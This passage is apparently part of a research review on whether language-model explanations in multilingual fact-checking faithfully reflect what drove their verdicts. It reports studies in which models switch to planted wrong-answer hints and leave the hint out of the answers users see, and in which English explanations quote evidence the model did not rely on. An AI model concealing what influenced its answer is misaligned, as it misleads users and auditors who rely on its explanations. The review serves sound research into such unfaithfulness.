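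In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, most of them current in early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice exam questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint.

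The rate of acknowledgement was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
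| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth hint moved the suggested answer to position A, and Young left it out of this comparison because it adds no text.

These rates are higher than those from 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the higher rates don't show that models have improved.

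The results also depend heavily on the judge. When Young scored the same cases by matching keywords and sending the unclear ones to three other models, the overall rate rose to 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B rose from seventh place, at 68.3%, to first, at 98.9%.

A keyword search also found that about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers that users see did. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the trace and answer in each case where a model followed a hint. In 55.4% of these cases, only the trace mentioned the hint, and in another 11.8%, neither did.

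Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer and didn't ask what had influenced them, so a short reply would omit most of the trace. Either way, a fact-checking system that shows a brief justification and hides the trace could leave out the reason for its verdict. Such hints can also appear in fact verification without anyone planting them, for example when a search result includes another organisation's rating of the claim. Models might treat that rating differently from a hint in an exam question.

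### Faithfulness or consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure only a model's self-consistency. They point out that a model's answers and explanations could agree even if different internal processes produced them.

To support the objection, they ran eight existing tests on the same 11 models, with 100 examples from each of five tasks. On the inference task, the share of Llama 2 7B's reasoning traces that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 58%, depending on the test. GPT-2's scores varied even more. Its answers hardly responded to the edits, so it scored 100% on the tests that use planted hints and rewording and 0% on the three tests that require a change.

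Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP to estimate how much each input token contributes to the answer and how much to the explanation, then measures how similar the two patterns are. It does not edit the trace or the wording of the input. They say this method gets closer to the model's workings but still measures consistency.

Siegel and colleagues reply that an insertion does reveal something about the model's reasoning. If adding a word changes the probabilities, the model's output depends on that word in that context, and an explanation may or may not reflect this dependence. They add that looking inside a model does not guarantee a better test. One method that uses a model's activations to identify which statements it treats as true often picked up unrelated features.

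The reply is more convincing when an explanation fails the test than when it passes. If inserting a word changes the verdict and the explanation doesn't mention that word, the explanation has left out an influence, whatever happened inside the model.

Tests of faithfulness still disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) used two measures of faithfulness to choose the best of a model's own explanations as examples for later prompts. The measures could differ substantially, so the model received different examples depending on the measure used.

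### Testing the tests on models with known reasons

One way to compare the tests is to give a model a known reason for its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* for four tasks, including a simple form of fact-checking. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they made one version of a model treat her as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer, usually by putting the false fact in the prompt. Both versions should answer "no", but an explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful only to the first. A good test should score that explanation higher for the first version than for the second.

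The table shows how often this happened on the fact-checking task. For tests that give a graded score, guessing would be right half the time.

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the trace short | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Replacing the trace with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 |
| Inserting mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 |
| Rewording the trace | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| CC-SHAP on the trace | 0.559 | 0.598 |
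| Insertion test | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Replacing the trace with dots was the best test for one model and the worst of the trace tests for the other. Rewording and CC-SHAP beat chance only slightly for both models. No test consistently beat chance across all four tasks.

The insertion test's zeros overstate its weakness. The test gives only a pass or a fail, and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a miss, so a test that passes both explanations scores zero. When they changed the trace tests from graded scores to pass or fail, those scores fell sharply too. On Qwen2.5, the score for cutting the trace short dropped from 0.752 to 0.030. This supports Siegel and colleagues' decision to measure the size of each effect.

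The fact-checking task has no retrieved evidence, and the researchers wrote the explanations to match the false facts. A test that fails under these conditions may do better on explanations a model wrote, although a smaller comparison with such explanations gave lower scores overall.

### Decodable inside, wrong on the page

Tests on outputs may not be enough, so another approach is to look inside the model. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) follows information through the model's layers as the model writes each token, and compares the result with patterns taken from pairs of faithful and unfaithful traces. The method therefore needs some other way to identify which traces are faithful before it can extract those patterns.

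Even when a model contains the right information, its text may not express it. Ananthula and Kumarappan (*Decodable but Not Faithful*, 2026) trained small language models so that a simple classifier could recover a checked fact from the internal states over a written rationale. For explanations of computer code, the classifier recovered the facts 98.6% of the time.

The rationales were still wrong in a follow-up with GPT-2. Given a sorting program, the model correctly labelled its running time as proportional to the square of the input's length, but its explanation described the program as adding up a list in a single pass. The explanations gave the correct running time in only about 18% of the reviewed examples, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

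Much of this failure came from the training data, in which the researchers had paired code with explanations of other programs. Making the internal training signal up to 10,000 times stronger didn't improve the text either, which is more informative. That signal rewarded the model for storing the fact, but the model had no incentive to write it down. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the accompanying explanation is faithful.

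Ananthula and Kumarappan also ran an experiment on FEVER, but it tested a model's internal states, not the faithfulness of written explanations. In a model trained from scratch, a classifier could predict the verdict 44% of the time from the states over the evidence and 98.4% of the time from the states over the claim. They suggest that the higher figure comes from shortcuts in the claim's wording, but the order of the input is a likelier reason. The evidence comes first and the model processes text from left to right, so only the states over the claim can hold a comparison of the two. When they replaced the evidence and kept the claim, the classifier on the claim's states switched to the new correct label in 96.0% of cases, which it couldn't have done from the wording alone.

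## Explanation quality in languages other than English

Most of the tests described so far used English text. In other languages, the first problem is often that the verdict is wrong. When a system labels a false claim "supported", its explanation will usually support that wrong verdict, and readers who believe the explanation are misled even if it is faithful.

### Verdicts in 25 languages

Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Fact Verification*, tested three small open models on X-Fact, a dataset of 31,189 claims from fact-checking websites in 25 languages. The models chose among seven labels, so their scores aren't comparable with scores on FEVER. The training data covered 13 of the languages, and the other 12 appeared only in the tests.

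| Language | In the training data? | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | No | 0.34 at best |
| Polish, Indonesian | Yes | About 0.31 at best |
| Portuguese, Italian | Yes | Mostly 0.18 to 0.22 |
| French | No | About 0.19 |
| Arabic, Georgian | Yes | Below 0.13 for every model |
| Bengali, Gujarati, Marathi, Punjabi | No | Below 0.13 for every model |

Training on a language did not guarantee a good score, and Norwegian scored highest despite having no training data. Results from an older model by Gupta and Srikumar, who built X-Fact, were closer to the expected pattern, with an F1 of 41.9% on languages it was trained on and 16.7% on new ones.

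Models generally did better in languages that use the Latin script. Shcharbakova and colleagues caution that the script itself may not be the cause, because language models often split text in other scripts into tokens less efficiently. Official support for a language also seemed to help. Qwen 2.5 had the best scores for Polish and Indonesian, both of which its developer lists as supported.

Some of the errors came from not following the answer format more than from checking facts badly. The researchers told the models to give the label in English, but Mistral Nemo returned no valid label for about 20% of claims, Llama 3.1 for about 6%, and Qwen 2.5 for under 0.4%. Mistral Nemo answered 325 Bengali claims in Bengali, and some of those answers may have contained the right verdict.

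X-Fact has no English claims, so the study can't measure the gap between English and other languages. Because the models date from 2024 and have 7 to 12 billion parameters, much larger current models may do better.

### Eight languages with professional fact-checkers

*EuroVerdict* (Russo, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of human-written justifications ("verdicts" in the paper) in German, Greek, English, Spanish, French, Italian, Polish and Romanian. Two professional fact-checkers per language, all native speakers with at least two years' experience, chose claims that fact-checking organisations had already rated false, partly false or missing context. They wrote a short, neutral justification for each claim from the published fact-checking article and added links to other evidence. The dataset contains 1,642 claims, about 200 per language.

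The researchers then had Llama 3.1 8B write justifications from the fact-checkers' articles. They varied the language of the prompt, whether the article was the original or an English machine translation, and whether they fine-tuned the model. They compared the output with the human texts using ROUGE-1 and asked fact-checkers to rate it from 1 to 5.

| Set-up | ROUGE-1, original / translated article | Rating, original / translated article |
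|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, English prompt | 38.7 / 33.6 | 4.3 / 3.2 |
| Fine-tuned, prompt in the claim's language | 39.3 / 34.2 | 4.2 / 3.4 |
| Not fine-tuned, English prompt | 32.5 / 30.2 | 4.1 / 3.3 |
| Not fine-tuned, prompt in the claim's language | 31.1 / 29.6 | 3.9 / 3.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, English prompt | 27.0 / 25.8 | 3.7 / 2.7 |

Russo and colleagues describe the loss from using translated articles as small. The ROUGE scores support this, but the fact-checkers' ratings fell by about one point in most set-ups. Fine-tuning with translated articles also raised ROUGE scores but left the ratings about the same. However, the ratings are weak evidence. The published averages are consistent with about 17 rated texts per set-up for original articles and 23 for translated ones, spread over eight languages. The ratings for the two kinds of article also came from different claims.

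The averages also hide large differences between languages. These are the ROUGE-1 scores with the English prompt:

| Language | Not fine-tuned, original article | Fine-tuned, original article | Fine-tuned, translated article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 29.4 | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Spanish | 38.8 | 47.4 | 39.5 |
| English | 42.9 | 47.0 | 47.2 |
| German | 29.3 | 37.8 | 42.2 |
| French | 30.7 | 32.7 | 27.5 |
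| Italian | 28.8 | 29.3 | 27.7 |
| Romanian | 29.0 | 29.2 | 26.0 |
| Polish | 29.1 | 27.8 | 23.2 |

Greek accounts for about half of the average gain from fine-tuning on original articles. Italian and Romanian hardly gained, and Polish got slightly worse. The Greek score dropped by 22 points when the article was in English, so I suspect that the Greek fact-checkers reused a lot of the article's wording and the fine-tuned model learned to copy the same passages. Each language had only 29 to 40 test claims, so differences of a point or two mean little.

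Step-by-step reasoning did worst, even though the model correctly labelled about 96% of the claims "false". The labelling was easier than this figure suggests, because every claim in the dataset is misleading and the model was given the fact-checker's article. Russo and colleagues suggest that the model built up errors over its reasoning steps, chose different arguments than the fact-checkers did, or replied in the wrong language.

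### English and Telugu

More than 200 million people speak Telugu, according to Chikkala, Vykopal and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu*, but the language had no public dataset of claims with justifications. They collected 5,006 claims in English, wrote justifications and translated everything with Google Translate. Three native speakers then corrected the Telugu, making 31,465 edits.

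They tested five language models with four methods. The simplest method gave the model only the claim. Two others retrieved documents automatically. The last, which they call automatic scraping, took passages from the source documents that came with the dataset. For Telugu claims, those passages were in English. The justification score, from 0 to 1, is the average of five automatic comparisons with the human text.

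| Model and method | English: verdict F1 / justification | Telugu: verdict F1 / justification |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, claim only | 80.2 / 0.464 | 43.0 / 0.343 |
| Llama 3 70B, source documents | 86.1 / 0.461 | 80.5 / 0.340 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, claim only | 75.1 / 0.459 | 70.7 / 0.390 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, source documents | 77.2 / 0.482 | 80.6 / 0.381 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, claim only | 57.0 / 0.463 | 49.2 / 0.305 |
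| Mixtral 8x7B, source documents | 84.1 / 0.483 | 73.9 / 0.283 |

Mixtral with source documents got the best justification score in English, while Llama 3.3 with no evidence got the best in Telugu. Source documents nearly doubled Llama 3's F1 on Telugu verdicts but did not change its justification score.

Chikkala and colleagues also reviewed 100 justifications by hand and found no clear link between verdict accuracy and the justification score. This is consistent with their full results, where the correlation between the two across the 20 combinations of model and method works out to about 0.26 in English and 0.06 in Telugu.

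The justification score may be unreliable. The researchers read the justifications and judged that using source documents produced good ones in both languages, yet in Telugu this method had the lowest score for three of the five models. They also found grammatical errors and mixtures of Telugu and English in the Telugu output. English evidence may encourage this mixing, which would reduce the overlap with a purely Telugu reference even when the reasons are correct.

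Some errors came from the mix of languages in the input. One claim was that India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, had inaugurated 44 bridges built by BRO, the Border Roads Organisation. A model misread "BRO" as "brother" and replied that the minister, not his brother, had inaugurated the bridges.

### Why overlap scores don't compare across languages

A lower ROUGE score in Telugu than in English doesn't show that the Telugu justification is worse. ROUGE counts matching words, and languages differ in how much they pack into a word. Take two ways of giving the bridge's opening date:

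| | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The bridge opened in 1934 | Köprü 1934'te açıldı |
| Generated text | The opening of the bridge was in 1934 | Köprünün açılışı 1934'teydi |
| ROUGE-1, splitting at spaces | 62 | 0 |

The English sentences share "the", "bridge", "in" and "1934". Turkish expresses most of the same grammar with endings, so the Turkish sentences have no words in common. ChrF, one of the five measures in the Telugu study, compares short sequences of characters rather than whole words, so it would register the shared stems. But it can't match a name in Telugu script with the same name in Latin letters.

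By default, the most common Python version of ROUGE discards everything except digits and the letters a to z. This removes every word from Greek text and splits French and Polish words at accented letters, so anyone scoring such languages has to replace that step. BERTScore, which compares word meanings, supports EuroVerdict's Greek result, since it also rose more for Greek than for any other language.

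BERTScore relies on a language model that may represent some languages poorly. In Chikkala and colleagues' results, nearly every Telugu score falls between 0.70 and 0.73, which they consider too narrow a range to show real differences in quality. The English scores are higher, from 0.86 to 0.90, but the difference between the languages could come from the scoring model rather than the justifications.

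Reference texts also differ in length across languages. In EuroVerdict, the human justifications average 15 words in German and 52 in Romanian, although all the fact-checkers had the same guidelines. Overlap scores are therefore safest for comparing systems on the same claims in one language.

### A small human evaluation in French and German

*Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* collected 5,170 French and 3,555 German claims with the fact-checking articles about them. Its models received the verdict before writing their justifications, which a language model graded without reference texts. People then scored the output of three models on 50 claims per language, from 0 to 10 for correctness, coherence and completeness.

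Two people rated the German texts but only one rated the French, so agreement between raters could be measured only for German. For justifications, Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance agreement) was 0.42 for correctness, 0.11 for completeness and −0.04 for coherence. The paper attributes the low values to a narrow spread of scores, and the raters' coherence scores did differ by less than half a point on average. But the paper averaged each rater's scores over the three models before comparing them, so the agreement figures can't show whether the raters preferred the same model.

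The human raters and the automatic judge both ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first. This agreement supports using the judge to choose between these models, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular justification is good. The automatic scores for the two languages were within about two points of each other on a 100-point scale, too close to conclude that either language is harder.

French and German fact-checkers rely on somewhat different evidence. According to the pipeline's own labels, 81% of the French articles used statistics, compared with 68% of the German ones, and the French articles also used more images and eyewitness accounts. A justification modelled on one country's practice could therefore look incomplete to readers in another.

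### Claims in one language, evidence in another

Reliable evidence is often available only in English. Irnawan, Fukumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Cross-Lingual Veracity Assessment for Explainable Fake News Detection*, built a system for COVID-19 claims that works in English and translates at both ends:

1. Three translation systems put the claim into English, and an automatic quality score selects the best version.
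2. A language model reduces the claim to key points and turns them into three search questions.
3. The system retrieves one piece of English evidence for each question and condenses it.
4. Llama 3.1 8B compares the claim with each piece of evidence separately, giving three explanations and three verdicts.
5. The majority verdict wins. The system translates one explanation that agrees with it into the language of the claim.

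The evidence stays in English because Irnawan and colleagues were concerned that translation would distort it, so a reader who doesn't know English can't check the explanation against its source. The reader also gets no sign that one of the three verdicts may have been the opposite.

Translating a claim can change what the system checks. Suppose a German claim says the Tarnholt Bridge was completed in 1932, but the translation says it opened in 1932. The evidence that it opened in May 1934 would then seem to refute the claim, although a bridge can open two years after it is completed. The explanation would be in fluent German and grounded in the evidence, but it would address a different claim. Irnawan and colleagues report that mistranslation of regional languages harms both retrieval and reasoning. Shcharbakova and colleagues cite similar problems with translating Chinese idioms, in a study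 where models trained on Chinese data outperformed translation-based ones by over 10%.

Translating the explanation back raised the share of explanations in the language of the claim from under 5% to between 97% and 99% on the three test datasets.

English evidence improved fact verification more in some languages than in others. On one dataset, the system's macro F1 was 0.81 for Spanish and 0.69 for French, compared with 0.65 and 0.59 for the same kind of model prompted without evidence. For Hindi and Arabic it scored 0.44, no better than the model without evidence. On a second dataset, though, it did better than that model in all four languages.

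The explanation scores are harder to use because Irnawan and colleagues measured each explanation's similarity to the claim, not to a human explanation or the evidence. An explanation that repeated the claim and added "this is false" would score very high.

### The CheckThat! competition in 2026

CheckThat! is an annual competition for fact-checking software. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks in five languages. Two of the tasks involve explanations.

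One task covers claims about numbers and dates in English, Spanish and Arabic. Each training claim comes with 20 reasoning traces from GPT-4o mini, and participants build a system that ranks such traces and derives a verdict from the highest-ranked ones. A trace counts as relevant if it leads to the correct verdict, although Struß and colleagues present the task as a test of reasoning quality. A trace that misread 1934 as 1943 would still lead to "refuted" for the bridge claim, so it would count as relevant.

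In the other task, which is in English only, participants receive the verdict and the evidence and write a full article with citations. According to *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), the article should contain the background to the claim, a discussion of the evidence and a conclusion that matches the given verdict. The lab therefore doesn't ask for written justifications in any other language.

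The article-writing system by Truong and Tian, described earlier, was an entry in this task. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) mentions that the organisers corrected the scoring program during the competition, so scores from before and after the correction may not be comparable.

### Missing tests and missing languages

EuroVerdict and the Telugu study measure how closely explanations resemble human-written texts. EuroVerdict's fact-checkers also rated how convincing the texts were, and the French and German rubric covers grounding. None of these studies tests whether an explanation reflects what led the model to its verdict. Faithfulness outside English has received much less attention, mostly in experiments that change the language of the explanation.

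Many languages lack the data for even the simpler comparisons. Before EuroVerdict, Russo and colleagues knew of only one multilingual dataset with written justifications, RU22Fact. It contains only claims about the war in Ukraine, in English, Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian. X-Fact has labels but no justifications for its claims in Arabic, Bengali, Georgian, Gujarati, Hindi, Indonesian, Marathi, Persian, Portuguese, Punjabi, Sinhala, Tamil, Turkish and other languages. It has no claims in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba or Amharic.

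Generated data can fill part of the gap in languages other than English. In *Beyond Translation*, Chung, Cobo and Serna (2025) used a language model to write 2.2 million claims from Wikipedia sentences in English, Spanish and German. Training on these claims improved verdicts in most tests. The method could extend to other languages, but it produces claims and labels without justifications. It also requires a model that already writes the language well, and such a model is least likely to exist for languages with the least data.

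## Experiments that change the language of the explanation

Fact-checking teams sometimes handle claims in languages that their editors or auditors can't read. An obvious remedy is to have the model explain its verdicts in English. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether this makes the explanations less faithful by keeping the input the same and changing only the language the prompt tells the model to explain in.

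They compared three conditions:

- English input with an English explanation
- Input in another language with an explanation in that language
- Input in another language with an English explanation

The other languages were Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The inputs came from FEVER, from the inference dataset e-SNLI and from the hate speech detection dataset HateXplain. The open translation model NLLB-200 translated them from English. Banerjee and colleagues ran the test on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

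Each reply contained a label, one to three short passages copied from the input, and an explanation of one to three sentences. The passages stayed in the input language even when the explanation was in English, so the deletion tests always masked words in that language. Comprehensiveness here counts the verdicts that change when the quoted words are removed, and sufficiency counts the verdicts that stay the same when only those words are kept.

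### How an instruction about language can change the evidence

It may seem odd that the explanation language could affect which passages the model quotes, since the model copies them before it writes the explanation. But the instruction is in the prompt from the start. Let $x$ be the input, $\ell$ the instruction about language, $\hat{y}$ the verdict, $e$ the quoted evidence and $z$ the explanation. The model writes them in order:

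$$p(\hat{y}, e, z \mid x, \ell) = p(\hat{y} \mid x, \ell)\; p(e \mid x, \ell, \hat{y})\; p(z \mid x, \ell, \hat{y}, e)$$

Because $\ell$ appears in every factor, "explain in English" can affect the verdict and the evidence as well as the explanation.

Banerjee and colleagues also asked for the explanation before the evidence. With Qwen and English explanations, this changed comprehensiveness and span agreement by at most 0.008. The order of the fields therefore matters little, but this result doesn't show how the instruction works.

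### From Hindi explanations to English ones

The largest relative drop in comprehensiveness was for Hindi claims from FEVER, with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Measure | Explained in Hindi | Explained in English |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.579 | 0.101 |
| Sufficiency | 0.334 | 0.612 |
| Span agreement | 0.197 | 0.243 |
| Accuracy | 0.741 | 0.735 |

Masking the words the model quotes would change 579 of 1,000 verdicts when it explains in Hindi, but only 101 when it explains in English. The words it quotes with English explanations overlap slightly more with the evidence annotators marked. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that English explanations tend to come with evidence that looks like a good summary but that the model didn't need for its verdict.

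Switching to English explanations lowered comprehensiveness and raised sufficiency in all 24 combinations of three datasets, four languages and two models. The fall in comprehensiveness ranged from 0.014 to 0.478 and was statistically significant in 19 combinations, with most of the exceptions in Bengali. Span agreement rose in only 16 combinations, so the trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness in the paper's title appeared in two-thirds of them.

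These are the FEVER results, with the score for native-language explanations before each arrow and the score for English explanations after it:

| Model and language | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Span agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Chinese | 0.931 → 0.500 | 0.124 → 0.389 | 0.255 → 0.198 |
| Qwen, Hindi | 0.579 → 0.101 | 0.334 → 0.612 | 0.197 → 0.243 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 0.634 → 0.240 | 0.298 → 0.524 | 0.206 → 0.251 |
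| Qwen, Bengali | 0.356 → 0.172 | 0.487 → 0.612 | 0.207 → 0.238 |
| Llama, Chinese | 0.170 → 0.138 | 0.712 → 0.749 | 0.247 → 0.169 |
| Llama, Hindi | 0.247 → 0.199 | 0.621 → 0.674 | 0.147 → 0.162 |
| Llama, Arabic | 0.317 → 0.120 | 0.573 → 0.691 | 0.224 → 0.284 |
| Llama, Bengali | 0.552 → 0.427 | 0.398 → 0.489 | 0.169 → 0.197 |

Comprehensiveness fell by an average of 0.37 for Qwen but only 0.10 for Llama. Chinese claims didn't show the trade-off, because span agreement fell too. Hate speech was also different, with span agreement falling in half the combinations. In one Chinese example, the model quoted a slur in its Chinese explanation but left it out of its English one.

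### Other explanations for the drop

The instruction to explain in English may have made verdicts harder to change, whatever the model quoted. That would produce the same scores even if the quoted evidence were no worse. With Hindi explanations, masking the quoted words changed 57.9% of Qwen's FEVER verdicts, and masking everything else changed 66.6%. With English explanations, the figures were 10.1% and 38.8%. Both kinds of masking changed fewer verdicts with English explanations in all 24 combinations. Masking random words in each condition would test whether the instruction had this effect, but the paper reports no such baseline.

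The paper also doesn't control for the length of the quotations. In its main example of the trade-off, a woman takes an umbrella because it is raining. With a Hindi explanation, the model quotes both the rain and the umbrella, and masking them changes the label. With an English explanation, it quotes only the rain, and masking that doesn't change the label. This may be because the model needed the umbrella, but the test also masked fewer words. Span agreement falls from 0.67 to 0.50 in this example, although the paper presents the example as a case of high agreement. Still, shorter quotations can't easily explain the overall pattern, because they should lower sufficiency as well.

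Another problem with FEVER is that the paper treats the claim and the evidence as a single input, so the model can quote the claim itself. In a Bengali example about Rabindranath Tagore's Nobel Prize, the phrase quoted with the Bengali explanation appears word for word only in the claim. Masking that phrase removes part of the claim the model is supposed to check, so a changed verdict is unsurprising. The sufficiency test, as defined, also masks any part of the claim that the model didn't quote. If the verdict stays the same, it may be a default answer, because the model no longer has a complete claim to compare with the evidence.

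### Is the cause English or the mismatch?

English claims with English explanations also had low comprehensiveness on FEVER (0.271 for Qwen and 0.201 for Llama), although their languages matched. Claims in the four other languages had similar averages with English explanations (0.25 and 0.22), but higher ones with native-language explanations (0.63 and 0.32). This suggests that English itself may matter more than the mismatch. Testing English claims with Hindi explanations would help separate the two, but Banerjee and colleagues didn't include that condition.

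The models may remember more facts in English and so need the evidence less. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they replaced one word in each reasoning trace with its opposite and measured the effect on the probability of the model's answer. On multiple-choice questions that mainly test knowledge, the edit affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. They suggest that models rely on their reasoning more often when they can't recall the answer.

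Their four models included the two that Banerjee and colleagues used. One of these, Qwen, showed almost no link between how much text exists in a language and how much the model relied on its trace for knowledge questions. Yet Qwen had the bigger drop on FEVER, which weakens the case for memory as the cause. Memory also can't explain the drops in comprehensiveness on e-SNLI, which averaged 0.14 for Qwen and 0.07 for Llama, because e-SNLI questions require little recall.

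Both conditions used the same Hindi inputs, so translation errors alone can't explain the difference between Hindi and English explanations. Bilingual annotators checked 50 translations per language and found that 2% to 4% no longer fit their original labels. The researchers removed those items, but similar errors probably remain in the unchecked translations. It's also unclear whether the results hold for claims originally written in Hindi or for much larger models.

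The evidence on plausibility is weaker than the evidence on deletion. Bilingual raters scored how convincing the explanations were, and their ratings correlated with span agreement at 0.67. But the paper doesn't give separate ratings for English and native-language explanations, so it doesn't show that readers found the English ones more convincing.

### Whether models reason in English anyway

Banerjee and colleagues' models gave their label first, without writing out any reasoning. Reasoning models do write it out, but not always in the language of the question. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) report in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that large open models almost always reasoned in English, even when they answered in another language. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) describes how the model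 typically translates the question into its dominant language, usually English or Chinese, reasons in that language, and then answers in the user's.

There are exceptions. *HealMed* (2026) examined traces from HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical reasoning model. All seven visible traces for Thai questions were mostly in English, but seven of the nine for Japanese questions were mostly in Japanese.

It is less clear which language the model uses internally. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) cites research suggesting that models represent other languages in an English-centred way. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reaches a different conclusion, partly because the models it tested usually answered questions more accurately in the original language than in English translation. That is only indirect evidence, since differences in accuracy don't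 show which language a model computes in.

Telling a model to reason in another language often doesn't work. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain instruction with a stronger method, which starts the reasoning trace with a sentence in the desired language and lets the model continue. The table gives the share of each trace in that language, followed by accuracy on general-knowledge questions. R1-Llama-70B is a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

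| Model and language | Plain instruction | Trace started in the language |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-70B, French | 10% / 0.76 | 93% / 0.78 |
| R1-Llama-70B, Bengali | 1% / 0.51 | 91% / 0.62 |
| R1-Llama-70B, Yoruba | 9% / 0.40 | 94% / 0.36 |
| Qwen3-14B, French | 1% / 0.72 | 94% / 0.64 |
| Qwen3-14B, Bengali | 0% / 0.69 | 91% / 0.52 |
| Qwen3-14B, Yoruba | 7% / 0.42 | 91% / 0.20 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that this control often reduces accuracy. It did for Qwen3-14B, but R1-Llama-70B became more accurate in French and much more accurate in Bengali.

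### Swapping and damaging traces

To find out how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace, Zhao and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model maths problems in one language, together with its own traces for the same problems in another. Accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.40 on Chinese problems with Telugu traces, and rose from 0.28 to 0.87 on Telugu problems with Chinese traces. This is strong evidence that the model used the traces, at least in maths.

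The language of the trace itself affected accuracy. Translating Swahili and Telugu traces into English usually improved it, even though the reasoning was meant to stay the same.

They also changed a number in the last sentence of each trace and counted how often the model gave the altered number as its answer. A model that does this is relying on its trace, though it may also be copying the number without checking it.

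| Model | English | Range across ten other languages |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 40–61% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26% | 28–63% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 7–56% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52% | 33–65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 2–20% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely on their traces more in languages other than English. That is clear for R1-Qwen-32B but not for R1-Llama-8B. Removing the last third of the trace lowered R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy by 0.26 in English, 0.30 in German and 0.20 in Bengali, so English didn't stand out on this test even for that model. In English, the model may have used its earlier steps to catch the wrong number, which would mean it ignored the damaged sentence but still relied on the trace as a whole.

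Results were less favourable in research cited by Resck and colleagues, where traces in various languages almost never mentioned a misleading hint that had been planted. None of these experiments on traces involved fact verification, so they can't show whether a trace about a Hindi claim accounts for the verdict.

### When the team reads only English

Banerjee and colleagues recommend testing faithfulness in the input language and treating English explanations as convenient summaries. Their results don't show that native-language explanations are faithful. With Hindi explanations, for example, the words Qwen quoted were enough to preserve only a third of its verdicts on FEVER. But the advice is easy to follow, because a program can mask Hindi words and compare the labels without anyone reading Hindi. Asking for native-language explanations also didn't reduce accuracy in any of the 24 combinations.

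A team that reads only English could ask for the explanation in the input language, then translate it and the quoted passages in a separate step. That way, the request for English would not affect which evidence the model quotes. None of these studies tested whether this improves faithfulness, and the translation can introduce errors.

In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) used a similar procedure to check reasoning on general-knowledge questions. They translated traces into English, removed the final answer and had a language model judge which answer the reasoning supported. For the six models they tested, the reasoning failed to support the model's own answer in 1% to 4% of cases in English and Spanish, and in 4% to 7% in Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean. But some of the difference between languages could come from the translation, and the judge agreed with people on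 the answer in only 15 of 24 examples (62.5%). An English-speaking auditor reading translated traces would have the same difficulty telling bad reasoning from a bad translation.

The case for English is stronger with reasoning models. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) found that making a 32-billion-parameter model reason in the language of the question instead of English reduced its accuracy on competition maths by 28.8% on average. Forcing a fact-checking model to reason in Hindi might therefore make its verdicts worse. If it reasons in English and explains in Hindi, the Hindi text is a summary of the English trace, so an auditor would learn more from the trace. However, Barua and colleagues point out that people who don't speak English have more trouble checking the steps in an English trace. Those people may be the ones who want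 to dispute a verdict.

Translating evidence is not enough when a model has to combine sources in different languages. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on questions that require one fact from each of two documents. When the questions were in Chinese and the documents were in different languages, the model got the first step wrong when asked about it separately for 33% of the questions it answered correctly, compared with 16% when everything was in Chinese. A deletion test on English questions showed that the first document still contributed to such answers. A step-by-step explanation could therefore cite the right documents and still misdescribe how the model combined them.

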